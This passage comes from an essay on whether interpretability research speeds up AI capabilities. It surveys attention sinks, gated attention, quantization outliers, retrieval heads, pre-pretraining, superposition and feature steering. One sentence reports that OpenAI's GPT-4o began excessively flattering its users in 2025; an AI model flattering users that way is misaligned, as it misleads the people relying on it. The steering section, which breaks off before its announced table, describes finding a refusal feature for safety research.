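Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, solved the problem by never dropping the first four tokens, a method they called StreamingLLM. On a book of 65,000 tokens, a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the 1,020 most recent. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, which shows that their position mattered far more than their content. Models stayed stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times as fast as with the only workable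 alternative, which recomputed the whole window for every new token. StreamingLLM doesn't lengthen a model's memory, because the model can't use a token once it has left the window.

Later work supports the softmax explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters trained with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to one. Sinks may still be useful. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Xiao's account of the discovery, reports that other researchers have found that sinks keep deep models from blending their tokens too much.

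StreamingLLM meets both of the criteria that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work, since Xiao's team studied the model's internals and tested their explanation by changing what the heads could see. But the explanation is shallow. It combines a property evident from the softmax formula with observations of where heads attend, and it leaves open how the weights give the first token its high score. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (April 2026) traces this score in GPT-2 to the interaction of a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's treatment of the position vector, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Engineers had built StreamingLLM into software from Intel, Hugging Face and Nvidia more than two years earlier, without this account of the circuit.

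### Learned sinks in released models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that use a learned version of Miller's extra term. The denominator contains $e^{b}$ in place of 1, where $b$ is a single number learned separately for each head. OpenAI cites both off-by-one attention and attention sinks for the idea. This is an unusually clear case of a leading company crediting part of a design to a finding about model internals.

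The term probably matters most in layers with windowed attention. In gpt-oss, alternating layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, so for most of a long text the first token is outside the window and can't serve as a sink.

OpenAI did not report how much the term contributes, but Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, did. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model with five windowed layers for each layer of full attention and the same kind of learned sink as gpt-oss. To test the design, Xiaomi trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens each. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

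| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 |

With the sink, the windowed model did better than the model with full attention. The windows cut the KV cache and the attention computation on long texts almost sixfold, but without the sink they would have lowered the scores of Xiaomi's model on general tests by two or three points. Xiaomi's engineers call their findings empirical and note that the theory of sinks is still an open research area.

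The result doesn't hold for every design. *InfiX-V1* (2026) used the gpt-oss sink with three windowed-attention layers for each full-attention layer and still lost performance. It came close to the performance of full attention only with more key and value heads in the windowed layers.

### Qwen's gated attention

The Qwen team at Alibaba removed sinks in a different way, by letting the model turn down a head's output after attention has produced it:

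$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

$Y$ is the output of the heads, $X$ is the residual stream after normalisation, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in smeared keys. If the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants. Their main tests used a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives some results. Its last column is the largest number in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

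| Version | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on each number of the heads' output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate on the output that can't fall below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The best version also raised the MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8, and the gates slowed the model by less than 2%. The extra parameters are unlikely to explain the improvement, because one gate per head added only 1.6 million and still beat a version with 400 million more parameters in additional experts, which had a perplexity of 5.964. Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without gates failed to train, while the gated one reached a slightly lower perplexity than it had at the ordinary rate. In a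 smaller model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gates lowered perplexity by only 0.05.

The largest gain was on long texts. With a context of 32,000 tokens, the gated and ordinary models scored almost the same on RULER, a long-context test. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that ordinary models rely on an attention sink that adapts badly to the new position encoding, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

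The table suggests that removing sinks was not what made the model better, since the gate that can't fall below 0.5 left the sink almost untouched and still produced nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to two other properties of gating. Ordinary attention multiplies by the value matrix and then by the output matrix with nothing nonlinear in between, so for each head the two act as a single low-rank matrix. A gate between them adds a nonlinearity, which lifts this restriction. Gates near zero also filter out information that the current token doesn't need, and the sink disappears mostly as a by-product of this filtering.

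The project began with a gate rather than with sinks. Gates have been common in neural networks since the LSTM of 1997, and the Qwen team became interested when one from another design kept helping after they had removed the mechanism it was meant to serve. They found the best place for it by trial and error, then used interpretability to find out why it worked. The analysis may have helped to persuade others. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper one of its best-paper awards and predicted wide adoption, and Alibaba Cloud reports that Alibaba had already put the gate into Qwen3-Next. But the gain won't be the same everywhere. In tests for *InfiX-V1*, combining gates with more query heads had no obvious advantage over simply adding key and value heads.

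### How a few large values spoil low-precision arithmetic

The last column of the table matters for the cost of running a model. Developers save memory and time through quantization, which is storing numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so the developer picks a step size and rounds every number to the nearest step. With 127 steps on each side of zero, a step of 0.0063 is enough to cover the numbers 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8 with tiny rounding errors. If there is also an activation of 60, the step has to be 0.47, and the three small numbers become 0.47, 0 and 0.94. Reducing the 60 to a smaller value doesn't help either, because models depend on these outliers and get much worse without them.

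In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), of the chip company Qualcomm, traced the outliers to attention heads that add almost nothing to their input. In one version of BERT, over 97% of the outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The head linked to the worst-affected coordinate gave nearly all its attention to those tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero.

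Their explanation of how this produces huge numbers starts with softmax, which never outputs an exact zero. To shrink the unwanted weights, training has to keep widening the gap between the sink's score and the others. Layer normalisation rescales each vector before it reaches the next attention layer, so a wide gap in that layer's scores requires a very large number in the preceding feed-forward layer's output. Because the weights never reach zero, the outliers grow for as long as training continues.

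One of their two remedies was a gate on each head, two years before Qwen's. The other stretches the softmax weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls below zero:

$$w' = \max(0,\; 1.03\,w - 0.03)$$

Any weight under about 2.9% becomes exactly zero, so the pressure stops. Converting BERT to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.49 to 1,294 with ordinary softmax, but only from 4.41 to 4.55 with the clipped version. This result depended on the clipping setting, since replacing 0.03 with 0.003 left the 8-bit perplexity in the hundreds.

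Miller read this analysis, thought it the best available, and proposed his extra term as a simpler fix. He was "99.44% sure" that it would resolve the outliers. But according to *Softpick* (2025), which proposes another replacement for softmax, Miller's version appears to work well against outliers only with a special optimizer. This suggests that the outliers have a second cause, which Anthropic had already been investigating.

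### Anthropic's search for the favoured directions

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (March 2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah asked why outliers appear in particular coordinates. Tim Dettmers, a quantization researcher, had shown that certain coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. This conflicts with the theory of the residual stream, which implies that no coordinate should be special. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a learned matrix, so rotating the stream and all the matrices to match would leave the model's computation unchanged. In the Anthropic team's test model, which had 1,280 coordinates, a large feature pointing in a random direction would contribute about a thirty-sixth of its size to each coordinate.

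They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. If no coordinate is special, kurtosis should be about 3. In their 200-million-parameter model, it was far higher, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers.

They then ruled out two possible causes of the outliers. Layer normalisation treats coordinates individually, so they trained a model with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was responsible, they rotated a finished model at random, and its loss barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as ordinary ones, but the kurtosis of the stream fell to almost exactly 3, so the outliers were evidently a side effect of training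 that the model didn't need.

The remaining candidate cause was Adam, the standard rule for turning error signals into weight changes (an optimizer). Adam scales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's signals. Because it handles every weight separately, it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively identified Adam as the cause and left direct tests to others.

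This study is mechanistic interpretability by any definition. The puzzle arises only from a theory of how components share the residual stream, and the experiments test that theory by intervening on the model. The study also suggested a partial remedy, since training with rotations removed the stream's outliers without increasing the loss, although Elhage and colleagues didn't try quantizing the resulting model.

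At least one later project, the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, cites the Anthropic study as its primary motivation. It compares Adam with a simpler optimizer that has no favoured axes and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The post explains outliers but doesn't offer a way to make models more efficient.

Two training methods follow the same diagnosis further:

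- *From Attention to Activation* introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the error signals before Adam scales them. Together with Miller's softmax, it gave a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose perplexity rose only from 13.3 to 13.6 at 4 bits. GPT-2's largest version, trained in the ordinary way, went from 23 to almost 8,000.
- *Understanding and Minimising* (2024) combines an optimizer that doesn't treat each weight separately with a redesigned transformer block. At 125 million parameters, the 8-bit perplexity was 14.9, compared with 63.4 for a standard model trained with Adam. The researchers tested the two changes in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

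Both methods resemble Anthropic's experiment, but that doesn't establish that they depended on it. Conjecture, another AI safety company, also suspected in *basic facts about language models during training* that Adam was producing the outliers by interacting with layer normalisation. Quantization researchers had strong reasons of their own to look for the cause. Outliers can also shrink without a change of optimizer. Qwen's gates cut the largest activations by more than 90% in models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The case for crediting Anthropic's study with any saving in large models is therefore weak, even though the study is the purest piece of interpretability research discussed here.

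### Retrieval heads and the KV cache

StreamingLLM removed every head's access to the middle of a long text. Research on specialised heads suggested that most heads could lose this access without harm as long as a few kept it.

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked models about it. They scored each attention head by the fraction of the sentence's tokens that received the head's strongest attention as the model copied them. A head that did this for six tokens of a ten-token sentence would score 0.6. Fewer than 5% of heads scored high enough to count as retrieval heads. When the researchers disabled those heads, the models failed to find the sentence and made up answers, whereas disabling the same number of other heads did little harm.

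This is a circuit-style finding about one kind of component, with causal evidence, and it extends the research on induction heads. Wu and colleagues also suggested using it to compress the KV cache. Xiao, who was one of them, did so later that year in *DuoAttention*. His team kept the full cache only for heads that need it. The others, which they called streaming heads, store just the sink tokens and the most recent ones. To sort the heads, the team gave each one a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixed two kinds of attention:

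$$\text{output} = \alpha\,\text{Full} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Streaming}$$

They then adjusted only the $\alpha$ values, using artificial texts with hidden passwords. This training kept the model's internal results close to the original while a penalty pushed every $\alpha$ towards zero. Heads whose $\alpha$ stayed high got the full cache.

DuoAttention cut memory use on long texts by a factor of up to 2.55 and sped up text generation by a factor of up to 2.18 in models where every head has its own keys and values. The gains were smaller, up to 1.67 and 1.50, in newer models where groups of heads share keys and values, because there is less memory to save. Accuracy fell very little. Combined with quantization, the method let a single 80-gigabyte GPU run Llama-3 8B with a context of 3.3 million tokens.

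The link from finding to method is closer here than for outliers, because DuoAttention's design makes sense only if a minority of heads do the long-range retrieval. However, DuoAttention finds those heads by optimisation rather than with Wu and colleagues' score, and an engineer could have done the same without knowing what the heads do. Developers who train a new model can also skip the search. Xiaomi decided in advance which layers would attend to the whole text, let training determine how the layers divided the work, and saved more of the cache than DuoAttention does. Identifying retrieval heads is therefore most useful to people who want to run an existing model at lower cost.

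### Potts's argument for a broad definition

Christopher Potts of Stanford thinks all of this belongs to interpretability, though he concedes that much of the work on attention was improvised and relied on intuition, unlike the structured analysis typical of the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he responds to colleagues who say that the field merely analyses models and hasn't improved them. He writes that sustained study of attention, including outlier values and attention sinks, "has led to numerous fundamental improvements". He argues that critics who place the step from analysis to improvement outside the field define it too narrowly.

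Some recent surveys agree with him. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency among the main applications of mechanistic interpretability. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and describes a progression in which researchers first exploited them, then explained them, and then eliminated them by "building on mechanistic insights". But Zunhai Su and Hengyuan Zhang worked on both surveys, so the two aren't independent. The progression also oversimplifies the history, since Qualcomm's gate dates from 2023 and Qwen's came out of a broad search.

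On the opposing view, this was ordinary engineering diagnosis, of the kind long used to debug software. Xiao says the work on sinks began as "a practical engineering problem". When a program failed at a particular moment, he plotted its internal state at that moment and found the cause. Miller likewise presented his extra term as a bug fix.

Potts is right that the fix for streaming depended on seeing inside the model, since researchers could have learned from the loss alone that something was wrong, but not what. But his definition of interpretability is too broad to settle the dual-use question. He writes that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If all such analysis is interpretability, then interpretability advances capabilities by definition, which doesn't help someone decide whether to publish a circuit. The Anthropic study and the work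 on retrieval heads are better guides to that decision than StreamingLLM, and they have had a smaller measurable effect on large models.

Potts also applies his standard unevenly. He says he has no success story for safety, and his example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users excessively in 2025. Developers found the causes by "free-form analysis", which he doesn't count as interpretability, although he does count the equally informal analysis behind the work on attention. He could answer that the attention researchers examined activations and that the people who fixed GPT-4o did not, as far as outsiders know. Even so, his account credits interpretability with a list of capability gains and no comparable success in safety, the reverse of the order Olah predicted in 2019.

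## Training dynamics, data and scaling

Interpretability researchers also watch circuits form during training. In principle, this could help developers choose better data, start training from better initial weights, or decide how large to make a model.

### Repeated data and the damage to induction heads

Web text contains many duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat good sources such as Wikipedia on purpose. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic measured how repetition affects a model. They trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main comparison, 90% of those tokens were unique and the other 10% were copies of a much smaller sample. The smaller the sample, the more times it was repeated.

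Repeating data did the most damage when the number of repetitions was in the middle of the range. A model with 800 million parameters trained on 0.1% of the data 100 times performed like a model about half its size. Repeating a larger sample a few times did much less harm, as did repeating a tiny one thousands of times.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation with rough numbers. A model of this size has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half as large has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data perfectly, and uses up so much capacity that it does no better than the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

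$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the trade even though the model gets worse at new text. The model can't memorise a large sample that it sees only a few times, and memorising a tiny sample takes little capacity.

All of this came from loss curves, and so did the most practical result, that the damage peaked at about the point where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero. A developer can watch for this warning sign without looking inside the model.

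The circuit analysis showed that repeated training data harmed the model's copying more than its overall performance. The researchers tested copying by measuring the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, the model did as badly on this test as one three times smaller, while its loss on ordinary text rose as if it were at most 1.15 times smaller. The attention pattern that identifies induction heads also weakened, on average as much as if the model were about 1.5 times smaller. At the second "Dursley", an ordinary two-layer model gave the ending "ley" a probability of 92%, and one trained on repeated data gave it 10%.

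This makes it plausible that memorised text crowds out induction heads, but the evidence is incomplete. The heads degraded disproportionately only when repeats made up a small share of the data. When the researchers compared the heads' contributions in two-layer models, they couldn't tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it. They also didn't test whether restoring the heads would recover the lost performance.

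A few passages that slip through deduplication many times can do far more harm than their share of the dataset suggests. Loss measurements alone are enough to show this, and developers already had good reason to remove duplicates. Hernandez and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found deduplication improves language models, and DeepMind's experiments with its Gopher model, which showed the same. More recent work on how much repetition a model can tolerate also doesn't rely on circuit analysis. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a formula for the penalty for repetition to measured losses, and finds that the penalty is steeper for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique text.

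The study still matters to the dual-use debate because of who did it and why. Anthropic's pretraining leads worked on it, Olah's interpretability team supplied tools and advice, and one stated aim was to give diagnostics to people designing large datasets. Interpretability researchers therefore helped answer a question clearly useful to anyone training a model, even if their contribution was not the most useful part of the answer.

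### Training on brackets first

Pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on artificial sequences before a model sees ordinary text, might form circuits early. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) had the most success with strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a partner but different types can cross, as in "([)]". A model with 1 billion parameters normally reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens of text. With about 30 million tokens of brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer.

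Hu and colleagues chose their artificial languages using linguistics and the theory of what transformers can compute. They looked inside the model only afterwards, to find out why the method worked. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets, trained the model on text, and then disabled the other half. The model did much better than when they kept a random half, so it was still using the heads that had learned brackets. Training on a language made of pure copying, such as "123123", didn't help however long it lasted, which fits poorly with the idea that the method works by teaching induction early.

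Other teams have reported even larger savings. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) first trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the output of simple algorithms, which made up 0.1 to 0.3% of the data. The models then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of ordinary text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

Savings on that scale would be very valuable to a large developer, but they have not replicated consistently. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment in languages from four families and found that the gain depended heavily on the setup and the random seed. Small models with one particular tokenizer did benefit in most of the languages.

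*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier result in which a model trained first on cellular automata (grids of symbols that change according to a fixed rule) ended with 5.4% lower perplexity than one trained without them. The researchers then changed the size of the random numbers used to initialize the token embeddings. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. At least in this case, the artificial data had partly made up for a poor initialization that a developer could fix without extra computation.

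They also asked whether the artificial data is worth its compute. In every comparison with a fixed budget, using all of it on text gave a loss at least as low as using some of it on artificial data. This held for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, and also when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. Adding artificial data on top of the normal budget helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion.

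The best evidence on the other side comes from larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) compares models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with and without 500 initial steps on brackets. At 3 billion parameters, the model that began with brackets averaged 62.3 on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of text, while the ordinary model averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. Starting with brackets therefore reduced the text needed by at least 21 billion tokens, for about 1% more compute. The average gain fell from 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7 billion, though the larger model also had less training for its size.

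These results conflict less than they seem to, because Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss and Yamaguchi and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which can improve with little change in loss. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that small models first trained on a stack-manipulation task scored up to 3.9 points higher than ordinary models on multi-step reasoning questions, with about the same perplexity. But Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most settings only once and didn't vary the initial weights, so a better starting point might shrink their gain as well. A saving at the scale of frontier models is possible but far from established.

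The two studies also differ on why brackets help. Hu and colleagues thought that brackets prepare a model for grammar. In the larger study, grammar scores didn't improve reliably, but the models got better at repeating a list from earlier in the text in all 12 combinations of model size and data that the researchers tried. Artificial tasks that required finding a specific earlier position all helped, but benchmark scores fell by 7.2 points with a task that only required noticing whether a token had appeared before. Recall also separated attention from its early substitutes, although here the researchers inferred its role from the models' behaviour rather than from a circuit.

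### Building the induction circuit in from the start

Two projects designed training around the induction circuit itself. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into ordinary text. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. The exercises were frequent at first and were phased out by the end of training. Every model used the same total compute.

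The induction heads became more active, as intended, but the models didn't consistently get better at learning from examples in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, the best variant averaged 24.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for the ordinary model, which did best on a set of simple pattern tasks. Disabling the strongest induction heads also hurt the ordinary models more, which suggests that the exercises had produced redundant heads. A developer who measured only induction activity would therefore have thought the method was working. The same caution applies to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which reports that adding suitable synthetic data made induction heads form faster in models of 14 to 160 million parameters.

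In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) got a much clearer benefit by putting the circuit in place before training. They first trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, then replaced its vocabulary, embeddings and output layer, keeping only the layers in between. After another 30 million words of training, this model had a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for one that started from random weights.

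To find out which parts produced the advantage, they copied selected parts of the trained model into a randomly initialized model. They also reset the same parts to random values in the trained model. The table gives the share of the advantage each version had.

| Parts | Copied into a random model | Reset in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
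| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| The same six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The first layer matters because it supplies a constant signal that the previous-token heads need. After working this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand in a randomly initialized model, using a few measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. The resulting model had a perplexity of 70.5, as good as with the full head start.

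This is a very direct use of a known circuit to improve a model. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to write it into the weights, and the model learned faster as a result. But the ordinary model formed its own induction heads after 15 to 30 million words, and by 100 million words the English head start had shrunk to about 4%. By 300 million words, models that had started on brackets were ahead, even though bracket training forms no induction circuit. The benefit of bracket training lasts longer, but nobody has identified its source as precisely.

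Large models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a head start that mostly disappears after 30 million words would save them almost no training. It might help for a language or specialist field with very little text.

### Grokking

Grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, is a more extreme example of a sudden change in training, and few such changes are as well understood. Neel Nanda's team worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number as a position on several circles and adds $a$ and $b$ by combining rotations. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by a sum of waves:

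$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ runs over a handful of frequencies. The sum is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

The team knew what to look for, so they could track the circuit through the long period when nothing seemed to be happening. The circuit had been growing gradually alongside the memorised answers. The jump came when weight decay, a standard rule that keeps shrinking a network's weights, removed the memorised answers.

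It is hard to point to any change in large-model training that came from this research. Developers already used weight decay. The circuit is specific to modular addition, and the network trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times. Stern and colleagues cite earlier research that found up to four passes over the same text nearly as good as fresh text, with returns falling quickly after that.

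Grokking could become more relevant if developers run out of text and have to repeat it more often. Stern and colleagues also mention work in which strong regularisation, a family of methods that includes weight decay, kept models improving well past the point where ordinary training overfits. That fits the explanation of grokking, but engineers can find the right amount of weight decay without it, by trying several values. The more distinctive benefit of understanding grokking is detecting an ability before it shows up in test scores. Barez and colleagues list forecasting a model's behaviour among the safety uses of research on training, so detailed understanding may help safety more than capabilities here.

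### Superposition as an explanation of scaling

Zhang and colleagues support using interpretability to improve models, but they attribute progress so far mainly to larger models, more data and more compute. Developers plan that growth with scaling laws, formulas for how loss falls as a model gets larger. They found these formulas by fitting curves, without knowing why the curves have the shape they do. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation based on superposition.

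"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" uses Anthropic's toy model of superposition, with some features more common than others, and varies weight decay to control how much superposition the network uses. With little superposition, a network of width $m$ represents roughly the $m$ most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss depends on how often the ignored features appear, so the shape of the scaling law depends on the data.

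With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but the directions overlap. When feature $j$ is active, the network also picks up a false signal for every other feature $i$, proportional to the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$ between their directions. If many directions spread out evenly in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlap averages about $1/m$. The loss depends on squared errors, so

$$L \propto \frac{1}{m}$$

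Widening the network from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions cuts the average squared overlap from 0.001 to 0.0005, which halves the resulting loss. This relationship held for many different feature distributions and failed only when a few features were far more common than the others.

Liu and colleagues then checked four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the output matrix as its direction. The squared overlaps fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the models' losses to

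$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The best fit was $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. They also derived a value of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

The match is impressive for such a simple model, but an exponent near 1 isn't specific to it. Liu and colleagues mention other theories that also predict loss falling as $1/m$, though under conditions that probably fit language models less well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would be to change the amount of interference in a language model and see whether the loss changes as predicted. The toy model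 also has no transformer layers. Real models become deeper as they become wider, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate.

"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" draws design advice from its theory. If superposition helps, encouraging it might let smaller models match larger ones, and making models ever wider is an inefficient way to reduce loss. The paper includes no language model trained to test this. Its main example is nGPT, an existing architecture that keeps its vectors at length one and trains faster than a standard transformer. The paper suggests that nGPT may work partly by promoting superposition. This explains an existing design after the fact, so the advice still needs a controlled test. If the advice is right, it would also push developers towards models that are harder to interpret.

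## Steering a model through its features

Developers can also steer a model after training by adding or removing features as it runs, without changing its weights. If steering could improve a model's mathematics or coding, it would be a very quick way to turn interpretability into a capabilities gain, because it needs no new architecture or further training of the model itself. Experiments since 2024 show that steering can change what a model talks about, but strong steering tends to make the model worse at other things. In the study with the most promising result for capabilities, researchers steered ordinary models to reason like trained reasoning models.

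### The operation and its side effects

Let $h$ be the residual stream at some layer, $d$ a feature's direction (with length one), and $\alpha$ the strength that the researcher chooses. Steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

and the later layers carry on from $h'$ as if the model had computed it. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature.

Suppose the stream is only two numbers long. The first measures how strongly the concept of a bridge is present, and the second measures how strongly arithmetic is. While the model works on a sum, $h = (0, 5)$. Adding the bridge direction, $(1, 0)$, at a strength of 5 gives $(5, 5)$, so the model now represents a bridge as well as the sum.

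Many researchers instead clamp the feature, which means holding it at a fixed value $c$. A sparse autoencoder measures the feature's current strength $f(h)$, and the researcher adds only the difference:

$$h' = h + \bigl(c - f(h)\bigr)\, d$$

If the feature is at 2 and the researcher clamps it to 10, this adds $8d$. Clamping it to zero removes it.

Steering at a large strength can damage abilities unrelated to the feature. With $\alpha = 50$, the example becomes $(50, 5)$. The arithmetic number is still 5, but layer normalisation rescales the vector before the next layer receives it. If it restores the original length of 5, the result is roughly $(5.0, 0.5)$, so the next layer receives only a tenth of the arithmetic signal. At a strength of 5, it would receive about 70%.

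Superposition makes this worse because the directions of real features overlap. At a steering strength of 5, a feature whose direction overlaps with the bridge direction by 0.1 receives a false signal of 0.5. At a strength of 50, the false signal is 5, as large as the real arithmetic signal was. The later layers also learned to process only the kinds of vectors that the earlier layers produce, and a strongly steered vector may be unlike any of them.

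### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration came in May 2024, when Anthropic had just extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of the model with this feature turned up, which the company put online for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports in a blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

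Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" and distinguished it from telling a model to pretend to be a bridge. The demonstration was good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes, which one can't establish by watching when the feature is active. But the change wasn't a capabilities gain, because it made the model less useful by causing it to mention the bridge in answers where the bridge was irrelevant.

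### The social-bias test

Five months later, Anthropic tried steering on a practical problem. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, and at the extremes the model was sometimes unusable. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features.

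Within that range, turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Setting a feature for considering multiple perspectives to a strength of 5 reduced the overall score on a test of social bias by about 3% and the score for age bias by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on that test.

Other effects were harder to predict. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Raising the anti-abortion feature by the same amount increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. One reason is that researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, and adding the feature may not have a matching effect. A feature that is active when people discuss bias could make a model either more or less biased.

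Anthropic also steered the model while it processed the question, so some of the side effects may come from the model misinterpreting the question. The measurements were noisy too, because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They suggest that adding a constant may push the model into states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for it, and propose rescaling features that are already active instead.

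Even within the best range of strengths, steering preserved the model's general ability but did not improve it. In a small preliminary comparison, prompting had about the same mix of intended and unintended effects as steering.

### Steering towards refusal

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model safer and measured what else changed. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and a dictionary of 24,576 features. To find a feature for refusal, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active as it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They tested candidates from this group and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe requests.

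The table compares clamping this feature with using a short system prompt that instructs the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised.

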